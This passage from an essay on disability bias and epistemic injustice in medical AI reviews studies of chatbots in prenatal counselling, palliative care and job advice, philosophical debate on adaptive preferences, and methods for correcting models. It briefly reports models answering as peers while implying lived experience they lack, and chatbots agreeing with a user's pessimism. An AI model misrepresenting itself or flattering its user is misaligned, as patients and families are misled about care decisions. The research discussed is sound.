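Meredith replies that the laws call for up-to-date information on the range of outcomes, not for positive information. Meredith also argues that neutrality can hardly be the standard if 61% of obstetricians present the diagnosis as bad news. This second argument is weaker than the first, because the fact that many doctors present the diagnosis negatively doesn't mean a chatbot should present it positively.

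A better reason to include the extra facts is that leaving them out is also a choice. No answer can include everything, and one that lists only complications is no more neutral than one that describes only happy adults. Parents want to know what their child's life would be like, and part of the answer is how adults with the disability fare and how people with the disability rate their own lives. If most people expect those ratings to be lower than they are, accurate information will make continuing look better on average. This influences parents, just as telling a patient that an operation is safer than they feared influences the patient.

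By the same reasoning, if adults with a condition report constant pain and low satisfaction, a chatbot should say so. It should also say when nobody has been able to ask them. A developer who included ratings from people with a condition only when those ratings were high would deserve Caplan's criticism.

Describing people with Down syndrome as cheerful gives them all the same personality and leaves parents without information about school, friends or work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, cite research showing that people often call children with Down syndrome "affectionate" and "cheerful" yet hesitate to include them in ordinary classrooms. Wu and colleagues interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about an AI system that plays people with Down syndrome, and found that stereotypes could come from the tone of its answers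 as well as their content. They did not interview people with Down syndrome, who might have objected to different things.

Parents also differ in what they want to hear, and when. A few of the British mothers, still in shock, found staff almost too positive, and one said she could not have coped with more information at the time. A chatbot could ask parents which topics they want to start with, as long as it tells them that information about adult life and support is available. Otherwise, parents who have only heard about complications may not know to ask for anything else.

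*Ableism is a value* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that prejudice against disabled people is a system of values, which facts alone often cannot change, so counselors should invite patients to think openly about what disability means. The paper may well be right about values, since two parents can both believe that adults with a condition rate their lives at 7.4 and still disagree about whether to continue the pregnancy.

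But discussing a patient's values is riskier than correcting a forecast, especially for a chatbot that might have the same conversation with thousands of people. The British mothers found it distressing to have to defend continuing a pregnancy, and a chatbot that keeps questioning a woman's reasons after she has decided to end one could distress her just as much.

Houtz and Mueller describe two arguments in the disability critique of prenatal testing. The first is that ending a pregnancy because of a disability is wrong, and the second is that parents often make this choice based on misinformation. A chatbot can correct misinformation without taking a position on whether the choice is wrong. Disabled people disagree about the first argument. Houtz and Mueller cite one study in which people who identified more strongly with their disability viewed such terminations more negatively, and others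 in which disabled people generally supported prenatal diagnosis.

### Questions at the end of life

Doctors may also ask a model about the care of a dying patient. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), Akhras, Antaki and colleagues tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with 100 questions designed to provoke biased answers and 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who was 30 years old in one question and 90 in the other. Three palliative care physicians judged the answers.

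On average, the physicians saw bias in 33% of the answers to the provocative questions and in 26% of the pairs. The most common problem in the pairs was that an answer might lead doctors to withhold care from one of the patients. However, the physicians often disagreed. At least one saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%.

The experiment varied ethnicity, age and diagnosis, but not disability as such. It compared cancer with dementia, liver failure, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Some of these conditions are disabling, and dementia in particular affects how others judge a person's quality of life. But every patient was seriously ill, so the experiment can't show whether a model would give different advice about two people dying of the same cancer if one had Down syndrome.

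The most common fault in GPT-4o's answers to the provocative questions, noted in 47% of the physicians' ratings, was that it did not challenge a biased assumption. The doctor of the man in the diving accident might ask, "Since his quality of life will be so poor, how do I explain comfort care to his family?" A model that only helps with the explanation accepts the doctor's prediction without making one itself. Akhras and colleagues did not test a question like this, and GPT-4o is now old, but a new test could easily include one.

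### Job advice and low expectations

Low expectations can also affect advice about everyday life. In *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 act as career counselors. The models read the hospital discharge summaries of 450 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 50 people with no psychiatric diagnosis, and suggested a job for each person three times.

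For the people with schizophrenia, 37% of Gemini's job suggestions were data entry clerk and 18% were library assistant. Nearly half of Claude's were library jobs. Gemini usually justified its choices by what the person could not do, such as cope with stress or deal with other people, and seldom mentioned strengths beyond basic ones like following a routine. Lange and colleagues contrast this with a well-tested approach that helps people with severe mental illness get ordinary jobs of any kind, including high-pressure ones. In trials, about 50% to 65% of participants found such a job, compared with 15% to 25% of those given standard help.

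The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret. Gemini suggested medical secretary in 47% of its answers about people without a psychiatric diagnosis, and Claude mostly suggested customer service, so both models gave narrow advice to everyone. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a job suited to returning to work or to a need for accommodations. The comparison group was also small, and 64% of it were women, compared with 31% of the group with schizophrenia. Gender stereotypes influenced some of the suggestions.

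Gemini suggested data entry clerk more often for people with schizophrenia than for the comparison group, where the job made up only 3% of suggestions. The difference is consistent with lower expectations of people with schizophrenia, though some may need a quiet job with little social contact. The models analyzed their own explanations, and no experts in supported employment checked whether the advice suited each person.

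The discharge summaries may be part of the problem. Hospital staff write them after a period of serious illness, mainly to record symptoms and treatment, and may not mention that a patient used to run a restaurant or wants to become an electrician. The models in this experiment had only these summaries, and they rarely took personal interests or ambitions into account. A human career counselor could have asked the patients what work they wanted.

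## Whether discounting disabled people's own accounts is an injustice

Asking patients about their lives only helps if the listener believes the answers. Some philosophers think there is good reason to discount disabled people's high ratings of their own quality of life, because their satisfaction may be an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to limited options.

### The case for discounting

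Suppose that five years after the diving accident, the man rates his life at 8 out of 10. A skeptic could argue as follows:

1. The injury took away many things he wanted to do.
2. People who lose options tend to stop wanting them.
3. Satisfaction reached in this way is poor evidence of how well a life is going.
4. His rating is therefore poor evidence of how well his life is going.

The first two premises are plausible for many people, so the dispute is mostly about the third. Philosophers usually illustrate it with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes two accounts of the fox's mistake. Jon Elster thinks the problem is that the fox changed his mind without reflection, because the grapes were out of reach, while Martha Nussbaum thinks it is that going without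 the grapes is a worse option.

On Elster's account, the skeptic has to show that the man is fooling himself. Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that a fox who deliberately learned to like a sweeter fruit on a lower branch would not have an adaptive preference. A man who can no longer play football and decides to take up chess is like that fox. Begon also cites Nussbaum's objection that few of anyone's preferences meet Elster's standard. Many people, for example, love their hometown mainly because they grew up there.

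On Nussbaum's account, the skeptic has to show that life with the disability is worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because the man's rating was supposed to help determine whether life with the disability is worse.

The third premise also depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, a man who has come to enjoy his days has a better life, however he came to enjoy them. If achievement, knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, he could be satisfied and still lack some of them. But disabled people can describe those things too. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed and needed her assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, which can't be explained away as sour grapes, and she also made art by mouth, had a lover and took her blender to restaurants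 so that she could eat with friends.

### Barnes's reply and the answer to it

Barnes also argues that the skeptic's reasoning would discredit testimony that we accept. Someone could tell a gay man that he thinks he is happy only because he has adapted to being gay. Most people would now find this absurd, so they need a reason to accept the same argument about a blind man. Barnes adds that majorities have often been confident and wrong about the well-being of women and of racial and sexual minorities, so they should be wary of their intuitions about disability.

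Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, replies that a skeptic can use the argument selectively. A skeptic who doesn't think being gay is bad for anyone has no reason to explain away a gay man's happiness. Marsh also thinks that appealing to the majority's past errors about minorities may prove too much. A hermit with no desire or capacity for relationships might make the same appeal to insist that his life is merely different, and many people would still doubt him.

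Marsh is right that the comparison with gay people does not settle the question. But a skeptic who applies the argument selectively needs independent evidence that the condition is bad. Such evidence is easy to find for constant pain. For blindness, many skeptics have only a feeling that it must be terrible, and research on forecasting shows that such feelings can be unreliable.

Marsh, who mostly plays devil's advocate against Barnes, gives a different reason to trust disabled people's ratings of their own lives. Everyone adapts, including the skeptic, who has presumably got used to some failures and to the prospect of dying. If adaptation discredits a patient's rating of 8 out of 10, it also casts doubt on the doctor's own 8. A skeptic therefore can't cite adaptation to doubt only the patient's rating, though either rating could still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes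 treating disabled people's ratings as uniquely unreliable as "a paradigm instance of epistemic injustice".

Some adaptation does hide deprivation. Begon quotes the economist Amartya Sen on "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife", who suppress their suffering to survive. If a government took their silence as proof that they needed nothing, it would never help them.

Begon resolves this by asking what the preference is supposed to be evidence of, since people can judge their own well-being reliably without being reliable judges of what society owes them. Suppose the man is content with four hours of home help a day because he has never had more. His rating of 8 may be accurate, but it doesn't show that four hours is enough. Even if a model correctly predicted his high satisfaction, an insurer would be wrong to use that prediction as a reason to cut his help.

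Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the main accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people's ratings of their own quality of life are distorted. A skeptic would have to argue that particular preferences of particular people are distorted.

### What personal experience can support

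Disabled people make several kinds of claims about their lives, and Marsh argues that experience supports some of them better than others:

- "I am happy and I value being disabled."
- "My disability does not make me worse off, or would not in a just society."
- "Disabled people in general are not worse off, or would not be in a just society."

The speaker is the best authority on the first claim. The second requires comparing their life with one they may never have had. Someone deaf from birth, for example, doesn't know what hearing is like. The dialysis patients got such a comparison wrong, but their error made kidney disease look worse than it was.

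No one can establish the third claim from a single life. The encyclopedia cites a review by Avram Hiller, who concluded that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower on average, and much lower with certain disabilities, but that most of them lead good lives. A doctor who doubts the third claim therefore isn't being unjust to the patient who makes it. But the first claim matters more for most decisions about that patient's own care.

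Some disabled people say the opposite. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily and wrote an essay titled "Do I Hate My Life? No. But I Do Hate My Disability". Marsh also cites a survey in which 58% of people with locked-in syndrome did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. A person can enjoy life and still refuse resuscitation, so this is weaker evidence of unhappiness than it may seem, but it should still worry anyone who cites only the majority who say they are happy.

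Disbelieving these people can be just as unfair. An advocate who told Dollar that she was really upset about stairs and prejudice would be replacing her account with a theory, much as a skeptic does when dismissing the man's rating of 8 out of 10. Stramondo notes that disability bioethicists, like mainstream ones, sometimes dismiss disabled people's self-assessments as adaptive.

### Two kinds of injustice

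The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their group. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make their experience understood because shared concepts were formed without their group's input.

Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds (2019), in *The Harm of Ableism*, give a clinical example of testimonial injustice. A wheelchair user tells a doctor that she has a recurring rash and suspects an allergy. The doctor replies that it probably comes from rubbing against the wheelchair. The doctor treats her unjustly by dismissing her explanation because she is disabled, when the doctor would have investigated it in a nondisabled patient. The doctor could still be right, since wheelchairs can irritate the skin, and ruling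 out an allergy after examining the rash would not have been unjust.

As an example of hermeneutical injustice, suppose the man from the diving accident tells a clinic that he lives independently, meaning that he hires his own assistants and decides when to get up, what to eat and where to go. The clinic's form defines independence as doing tasks without help, so a nurse records him as "fully dependent". The nurse believes him, but the form has no way to record independence in his sense.

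Many disabled people already use "independence" in the man's sense, so the concept already exists. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds draw on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, who argues that marginalized groups often have the concepts they need and that people with more power don't bother to learn them. Dotson calls this contributory injustice. If Dotson is right, the clinic can learn the concept from its patients and improve its form without a new theory of independence.

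### From prejudice to medical error

Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds argue that ableism causes medical errors that more medical facts alone would not prevent. They define ableism as the assumption that living in an "abnormal" body must be both different and worse. A doctor who assumes this may have all the relevant facts and still misinterpret them.

Besides testimonial injustice, they describe three ways this can happen. The first is overconfidence, when a doctor who understands the medicine of spinal injuries assumes they also know what life with one is like. The second is erasure, when a subject never comes up. Doctors who assume that disabled people don't have sex, for example, may not offer them screening for cervical cancer or HIV. The third is derailing, when the disability takes over the conversation and the doctor overlooks the actual complaint. Patients who expect any of this may say less,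 which leaves the doctor with even less information.

Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds describe much of their analysis as speculative, because few studies have examined how ableism affects communication between doctors and patients. They cite a finding that people with cerebral palsy are three times as likely to experience adverse events in care as adults without pre-existing communication difficulties. This fits their hypothesis, but rushed staff or difficulty communicating could produce the same result without prejudice. In a stronger test, actors would report the same rash to doctors, sometimes using a wheelchair and sometimes not, and researchers would count how often the doctors asked about allergies.

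The bioethicist Anita Ho has identified a dilemma about trust. Patients who don't trust their doctors tend to have worse outcomes, but disabled patients who trust an overconfident doctor may be harmed as a result. The same dilemma arises with a chatbot that usually gives good medical advice but is wrong about life with a disability.

### When the listener is a model

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's ideas to systems that produce text and images. Two of the four problems it describes are most relevant here. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces and spreads prejudiced views from its training data. In hermeneutical ignorance, a model misrepresents people because it lacks cultural understanding.

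Their example of hermeneutical ignorance is a set of AI-generated group selfies in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors from past centuries have broad, modern American smiles. The unrealistically cheerful posts that models wrote as disabled people may be a similar case.

Their main example of amplified testimonial injustice is less convincing. In 2023, testers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT for 100 false narratives. It produced 80 with GPT-3.5 and all 100 with GPT-4. One was that the parents of children killed in a school shooting were actors. This shows that the models would repeat a slander on request, which is different from disbelieving someone. The models are also long out of date, and none of the examples concerns disability.

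Huang and colleagues' experiment on stigmatizing medical notes comes closer. The models received the patient's account only through a skeptical doctor's notes, and they tended to act on the doctor's doubt.

A patient often has no chance to give the model his own account. When the man's doctor asks a chatbot about life after a C3 injury, the chatbot answers without hearing from the man, so it hasn't disbelieved him. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user might accept the doctor's pessimism and later accept the man's satisfaction if he asked it himself.

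Kay and colleagues point out that a biased account from a generative model can reach a huge audience and seem objective, and that it is hard to retract. Relying on the same model can also make a second opinion worthless. Suppose each of two doctors independently has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a patient's account. The chance that both do is 9%. If both simply repeat the answer of a model with the same error rate, it is 30%. Real doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since many doctors share the same training and assumptions.

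### Trusting a score over the patient

In the usual form of testimonial injustice, the listener gives the speaker too little credibility. Kay and colleagues argue that the algorithmic form also requires people to give the machine too much credibility. The most developed medical example is software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) presents its use as a case of epistemic injustice caused by machine learning.

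Suppose a patient in pain says that she takes her pills as prescribed, but software rates her as high risk. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023), a short piece by Pozzi, gives three reasons not to judge her honesty by the score. Doctors may trust a computer more than the evidence justifies. The score may reflect a misleading correlation, particularly if she belongs to a disadvantaged group. And the same error can affect many patients.

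In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns defends such systems when they are rigorous. The defense is partly convincing, because doctors also misjudge patients, and some patients do hide drug use. If a score were more accurate than a doctor's impression, ignoring it could harm the patient, and might even expose her to the doctor's prejudice.

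But accuracy has to be tested. The first outside evaluation of an opioid risk score from Epic, a major supplier of medical records software, had discouraging results, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

The case for trusting a score over the patient is much weaker for quality of life than for opioid use. A patient may have a reason to lie about opioids, and a later overdose can prove a reassuring answer wrong. But a model that estimates how satisfied the man is with his life is predicting an answer he could give himself. The estimate is useful mainly when nobody can ask him, or when the question is about a future he hasn't experienced yet.

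A patient can't correct an estimate he never sees. Kay and colleagues describe a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole based on a risk program and stayed in prison even after he gave officials evidence for his case. The patient's family may never learn that the doctor's gloomy forecast came from a chatbot, so they would not know to question it.

### Whether a model can commit an injustice

*Equity Bias* (2026), a proposed ethical framework for AI design, says that AI systems "commit testimonial and hermeneutical injustice". Taken literally, the claim about testimonial injustice is doubtful, because Fricker's definition requires a prejudiced listener and it is unclear whether a language model has beliefs or attitudes at all. If it has none, it could be consistently wrong about people without being prejudiced against them, just as a bathroom scale can read five pounds too heavy.

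The people who build, buy and use a model can still be responsible. A developer may learn from disabled testers that a model dismisses their accounts and release it anyway. A hospital may buy the model without checking for this problem, and a doctor may believe it over the patient. Kay and colleagues warn that the people who build these systems are less likely to notice such failures, even when someone shows them the evidence. Saying that "the AI" committed the injustice can make it easier for developers, hospitals and doctors to avoid blame.

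Hermeneutical injustice is easier to attribute to a system because it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. The clinic's form contributed to it, and a model that always summarized "I direct my own care" as "fully dependent" would also contribute to it, for every patient whose notes it processed.

### When an accurate average doesn't fit

Suppose a model correctly says that people with the man's injury rate their lives at 6 on average, while he says 8. His doctor could treat the average as a starting point and his answer as much stronger evidence. If the answer gets four times the weight of the average, the doctor's estimate is:

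(6 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 7.6

If the doctor distrusts him and reverses the weights, the estimate falls to 6.4. The average is the same in both calculations, so any injustice lies in how little weight the doctor gives his answer.

A harder case is a patient without a disability who also says 8 and whose group averages 7.5. With the same trust in the patient's answer, the estimate is 7.9. The doctor's estimate for the disabled patient is 0.3 points lower, purely because of his group. Someone who cares only about accuracy would accept this, since even sincere ratings contain some random error, but someone who thinks people have a right to be judged as individuals would object. The simplest solution is to accept each patient's own satisfaction rating and use averages only when there is none.

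An average can also describe hardly anyone in the group. Marsh points out that a small minority who greatly dislike their disability could lower the average for everyone. If 90% of people with a condition rate their lives at 7.5 and the rest at 3, the average is 7.05. A chatbot that used this average to tell every patient to expect "slightly lower satisfaction" would be wrong about all of them.

### Whether a false estimate is wrong in itself

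Suppose a student asks a chatbot how people with tetraplegia rate their lives on average. The chatbot's estimate is 3, but the true average is 6. The student soon forgets the answer, and no disabled person ever hears about it. The estimate is biased, but it is hard to say who has been wronged.

An outsider's honest error in forecasting life with a disability is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice leads the outsider to disbelieve people who have the disability. Quality-of-life bias and epistemic injustice are therefore different problems. A doctor could even treat a patient unjustly by ignoring what he says and still guess his satisfaction correctly.

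Marsh gives a reason to think that some false judgments are morally wrong even if they have no further consequences. If Barnes is right about disability, skepticism about disabled people's accounts could be disrespectful as well as painful to them, and the risk of serious disrespect is a reason for caution when the facts are uncertain. This applies more clearly to a doctor, who can be disrespectful, than to a model. But a developer who knows that an estimate is false and doesn't bother to correct it also shows disrespect. And since a popular chatbot may give the same answer to thousands of people, some of them are likely to be deciding about treatment.

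### Who speaks for people who cannot

None of these arguments settles what a doctor should do when a patient can't answer. Barnes writes only about physical disabilities, and Begon sets severe cognitive impairment aside. Relatives usually speak for such patients, and doctors can unfairly discount their testimony too. Michael Hickson's wife believed that he had a good quality of life and would have wanted treatment. Stahl acknowledges that his wife could have been mistaken, but sees little reason to think that a hospital team that had never met him before his stay knew him better.

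Relatives can also be wrong. Fiester discusses "Mr. J", an 82-year-old man with advanced dementia. Specialists took his moaning and grimacing as signs of pain, but his children insisted he wasn't in pain and rejected suggestions of pain medication. A patient's behavior is evidence of how he feels even when he can't speak, and being a relative or a doctor shouldn't be enough to entitle someone to dismiss it.

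Stahl describes a compromise by the disability scholars Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers, who argue that doctors should generally presume a patient wants to live but accept various kinds of evidence otherwise, including what friends remember. A court relied on witnesses who said that Terri Schiavo, an American woman diagnosed as being in a permanent vegetative state, would not have wanted to live that way.

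Schiavo formed her wishes before her brain injury, so they reflected an outsider's view. For most disabilities, this would be a reason for caution, because people often adapt better than they expect. But if the diagnosis was right and she had no experiences at all, she could not have adapted. The reason for caution is stronger for patients who are still conscious, and doctors sometimes mistakenly think such patients are unconscious, as they did with the man who enjoyed watching hockey.

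Written instructions solve only part of the problem because, according to Fiester, only 37% of Americans have any. Among people who do, 92.7% want limited care at the end of life and 1.9% want every possible treatment. People who want everything rarely write it down, and some religious patients avoid such documents because they believe the decision belongs to God. A model trained mainly on these documents could predict that almost nobody wants full treatment, and its predictions would be least accurate for people who left no instructions.

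People who have had profound intellectual disabilities since birth may never have been able to state any wishes. The best evidence often comes from those who know how they show pleasure and distress. A model has only what someone types into it. If the notes mention a woman's feeding tube and seizures but not that she laughs whenever her brother sings, the model cannot take that into account.

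## Using disabled people's own accounts to correct models

Disabled people can provide two kinds of information that might correct a model's view of their quality of life. A rating, such as 7 out of 10, shows how satisfied someone is, and an account in their own words shows what that life involves. Developers can use this information in six ways:

| Method | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
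| Selecting training text | The text from which a model first learns | Training a new model |
| Fine-tuning | The model's internal numbers, through further training on a small collection | Preparing examples and checking for side effects |
| Preference ratings | Which answers post-training rewards | Recruiting and paying enough disabled raters |
| Retrieval | The documents in the model's input | Building and maintaining an archive |
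| Written instructions | The instructions in the model's input | Very little |
| Evaluation | Nothing in the model, only what the developer knows about it | Recruiting testers for each new version |

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these methods brings a model's quality-of-life estimates closer to disabled people's own ratings. The existing experiments concern job applications and offensive language, so they show at most that a method can change a model's judgments about disability.

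### Training on insiders' accounts

In the made-up example about blindness, sighted people wrote 80% of the passages, and 60% of all the passages described blindness as a misfortune (70% of those by sighted people and 20% of those by blind people). If a developer gave the passages by blind people enough extra weight to count for half of the total, the overall share would fall to 45% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2). The developer would first need to know whether each writer was blind, which online text rarely shows.

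Interview archives avoid this problem. The University of Oxford has one called Health Experience Insights (HEXI), which began in 2001 and was previously published at Healthtalk.org. *Healthtalk* (2024), a University of Edinburgh library catalog entry, gives its size as about 25,000 video clips on more than 90 health issues. If each clip contains 400 words, the archive has 10 million words, or one millionth of a training set of 10 trillion words. An archive this small would probably have little effect on a model unless the developer gave it much more weight.

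Fine-tuning gives a small collection of disabled people's accounts more influence on a model because it continues the training on that collection alone. A developer could pair descriptions of real people with those people's ratings of their own quality of life, then train the model to predict the ratings. This is the most direct way to change the model's estimates, but a model that predicts the ratings accurately could still give a family a bleak description of life with a disability.

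Fine-tuning on interviews could also teach a model to talk like an insider without making it more accurate. Models already talk this way on request. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models respond as peers to people caring for relatives with dementia. Some answers implied personal experience that no model has. The researchers recommend using real caregivers' stories, with their sources clearly indicated, and directing people to human peers when lived experience matters most.

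No published medical system appears to use HEXI for fine-tuning or retrieval. The closest example involves a Japanese archive that follows Oxford's methods. *Adverse Event Signal Detection Using Patients’ Concerns in Pharmaceutical Care Records* used 508 of its transcripts, from 52 people with breast cancer, as test data to see whether AI models could find signs of side effects. The experiment did not concern quality of life.

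### What disabled raters reward

Developers could also ask disabled people to compare a model's answers during post-training. If people who use ventilators consistently rejected gloomy answers about life on a ventilator, the model would become less likely to produce them.

An ordinary panel of raters would not be enough. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) used 262 raters from US survey panels, sampled to match the population by age and race or ethnicity. If a condition affects one person in 500, a panel of that size would more likely than not include nobody who has it.

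Disabled raters may also reward qualities other than accuracy. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people read short stories about characters with disabilities like their own, mark ableist phrases, explain the problems and suggest corrections. The researchers combined these comments into one set of notes for each story, and GPT-4o wrote another set. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that both came from AI.

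They agreed with the two sets equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. But overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% preferred the community's, and the rest had no preference. They found GPT-4o's notes clearer and more consistent, and the community's more empathetic and better grounded in experience.

This does not show that GPT-4o understands ableism better than disabled people do. The community's notes merged many people's comments, while GPT-4o drafted the explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited. Some readers found the result wordy or noticed that the corrections did not fit the explanations, and a skilled disabled writer might have done better.

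The result does show a problem with using preferences for training. If raters choose the clearer of two answers, a model could learn to write clearly while still describing disability pessimistically. Developers could reduce this risk by asking raters a separate question, such as whether an answer accurately describes their own lives.

### Adding accounts when the model answers

With retrieval, a program searches an archive and adds relevant passages to the model's input. When the doctor treating the man from the diving accident asks about life after a C3 injury, the program could find interviews with people who have similar injuries and survey data on their average life satisfaction. The chatbot would then base its answer on this material and could show the doctor the sources.

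The model stays the same, so a doctor who used it without the archive would get the old answer. Also, if the program happened to return three interviews with wheelchair athletes, the family might take them as typical, which is a good reason to include the survey average too.

A patient's own account can also be part of the model's input. *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026) describes a system that draws out the stories of people with chronic illnesses in conversation, splits each story into separate claims with the person's own words attached, and then writes versions for different audiences. The model's instructions include "preserve and mirror their exact words". A system like this might have recorded what the man meant when he told the clinic that he lives independently.

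The same system can present composite perspectives of people with lived experience. These may help someone reflect, but they are weaker evidence than an interview with a real person.

### What written instructions changed

Giving the model instructions takes the least effort and is the only method tested directly for reducing disability bias in a language model's decisions. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, had GPT-4 compare two resumes for a research job. The resumes were the same except that one also listed an award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to disability. The researchers made six versions of this longer resume and ran ten comparisons for each.

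They then repeated the experiment with a customized GPT-4 whose instructions emphasized disability justice and inclusive hiring and told it to avoid assumptions. The table shows how many times out of ten the longer resume came first.

| Disability mentioned | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
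| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The overall improvement was statistically significant, but among the individual versions, only those for deafness and disability in general improved significantly. Each version had only ten comparisons, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. GPT-4 had also failed to declare a tie in three of ten comparisons between identical resumes that mentioned no disability.

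GPT-4's explanations suggest why it ranked the longer resumes lower. It criticized the candidate with cerebral palsy for a narrow focus on "AI for cerebral palsy", although both resumes described the same research. Even with the instructions, it suggested that a focus on disability justice might mean less experience in other areas.

The experiment can't distinguish a model that has become fairer from one that now favors disabled candidates. The longer resume, which mentioned a disability, was always at least as good as the other, so either change would have moved it up in the ranking. Researchers could separate the two by adding a comparison in which the resume that mentions a disability is clearly weaker. The same problem would arise with quality-of-life estimates, because an instruction to be less negative might simply raise all of them.

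An instruction to avoid an error may not include the information needed to correct it. *Who Gets Left Behind?* includes a prompt that tells a model to cover nine categories of disability where relevant and to avoid "stereotypes or assumptions". A model that followed this prompt perfectly would still need another source for how people with tetraplegia rate their lives. More guidance doesn't always help. When Smith and colleagues first tried to train GPT-4o with material on ableism, its notes became inconsistent and too critical.

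### Testing models against disabled people's judgments

Evaluation improves a model only if the developer acts on the results. The workshops behind the Microsoft study by Kim and colleagues show that disabled people can help decide what to test, in addition to scoring the answers. Which disabled people take part also matters, particularly when a model has users in many countries.

For *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated how ableist social media comments were, from 0 to 10. Eight models, four developed in each country, also rated them. On the 85 comments that the dataset classed as ableist, the American participants averaged 6.47 and the Indian participants 6.97. The American models' averages were higher, from 7.61 to 9.32, while the Indian models' averages ranged from 4.01 to 7.04.

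The American and Indian raters had similar averages overall but differed widely on particular comments. The Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, and some found it controlling or passive-aggressive. The Indians rated it only 1.63 and generally took it as encouragement. Only three to five people rated each comment, so the figures for single comments are rough.

The researchers also told the models that the setting was India. This significantly changed the scores of only one model, Nanda, whose average fell from 7.04 to 6.71, slightly further from the Indian participants' average.

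The language of the test mattered more. The American models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity score of 8.32 in English but 3.17 in Hindi, although Indian participants' ratings generally did not differ significantly between the two languages. A developer who tests a model only in English could therefore miss a problem that affects Hindi speakers. The same could be true of quality-of-life estimates, which this study did not examine.

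### When the people who write are not typical

Before chatbots became popular, Thompson, Introne and Young (2018) tried to measure health utility from online posts in *Determining Health Utilities through Data Mining of Social Media*. They wanted an alternative to expensive interviews. In one of these interviews, the standard gamble, patients imagine a drug that will either cure them or kill them and state the highest risk of death they would accept. Someone who would accept a 20% risk has a utility of 0.8.

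The researchers collected tweets about 60 conditions with published utilities. They trained a program to sort the conditions into mild and severe, using clues such as emoticons, capital letters and the words "hate" and "die". The program was right 72% of the time on conditions outside its training data.

The program had modest success at reproducing existing numbers, but this can't show whether those numbers are right. Blindness had a utility of 0.47, the lowest in the test set and lower than dementia's 0.54. Classifying blindness as severe counted as correct, and would have even if 0.47 were far too low. The researchers also did little to separate tweets by people with a condition from tweets about it, and one of their example tweets encourages screening for prostate cancer. They warned that future work would have to consider who was posting.

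Even if every writer has the condition, some people write more than others. Suppose 1,000 people have a certain disability, and each of their posts accurately reflects how satisfied the writer is. The table shows what happens if satisfied people post three times as often as everyone else, or if people in crisis post six times as often.

| Group | Rating | People | Posts if satisfied people post more | Posts if people in crisis post more |
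|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 8 | 600 | 1,800 | 600 |
| In between | 5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| In crisis | 2 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| **Average rating** | | **6.5** | **7.3** | **5.0** |

The true average is 6.5, but a model trained on the posts could estimate 7.3 or 5.0, depending on who posts more. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not correct this error.

Linking posts to survey ratings can correct this. Researchers would ask the writers to rate their lives at about the time they post, then run a separate representative survey to find out how common each rating is. Each post gets a weight equal to its group's share of the people divided by its share of the posts. When people in crisis post more, they are 10% of the people but write 40% of the posts, so each of their posts gets a weight of 0.25. The other two groups' posts get a weight of 1.5. The weighted average is then correct:

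(0.4 × 1.5 × 8) + (0.2 × 1.5 × 5) + (0.4 × 0.25 × 2) = 6.5

A developer who needs only the average can take it from the representative survey. The weights are useful for choosing text because they let a model learn from satisfied and unhappy people's stories in realistic proportions. They can't correct for a group in which nobody posts, or for differences within a group between people who post and people who don't.

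Interview archives need a similar correction. Oxford's researchers use maximum variation sampling, which means they look for people whose experiences differ as much as possible. This is a good way to show families the range of possible lives, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

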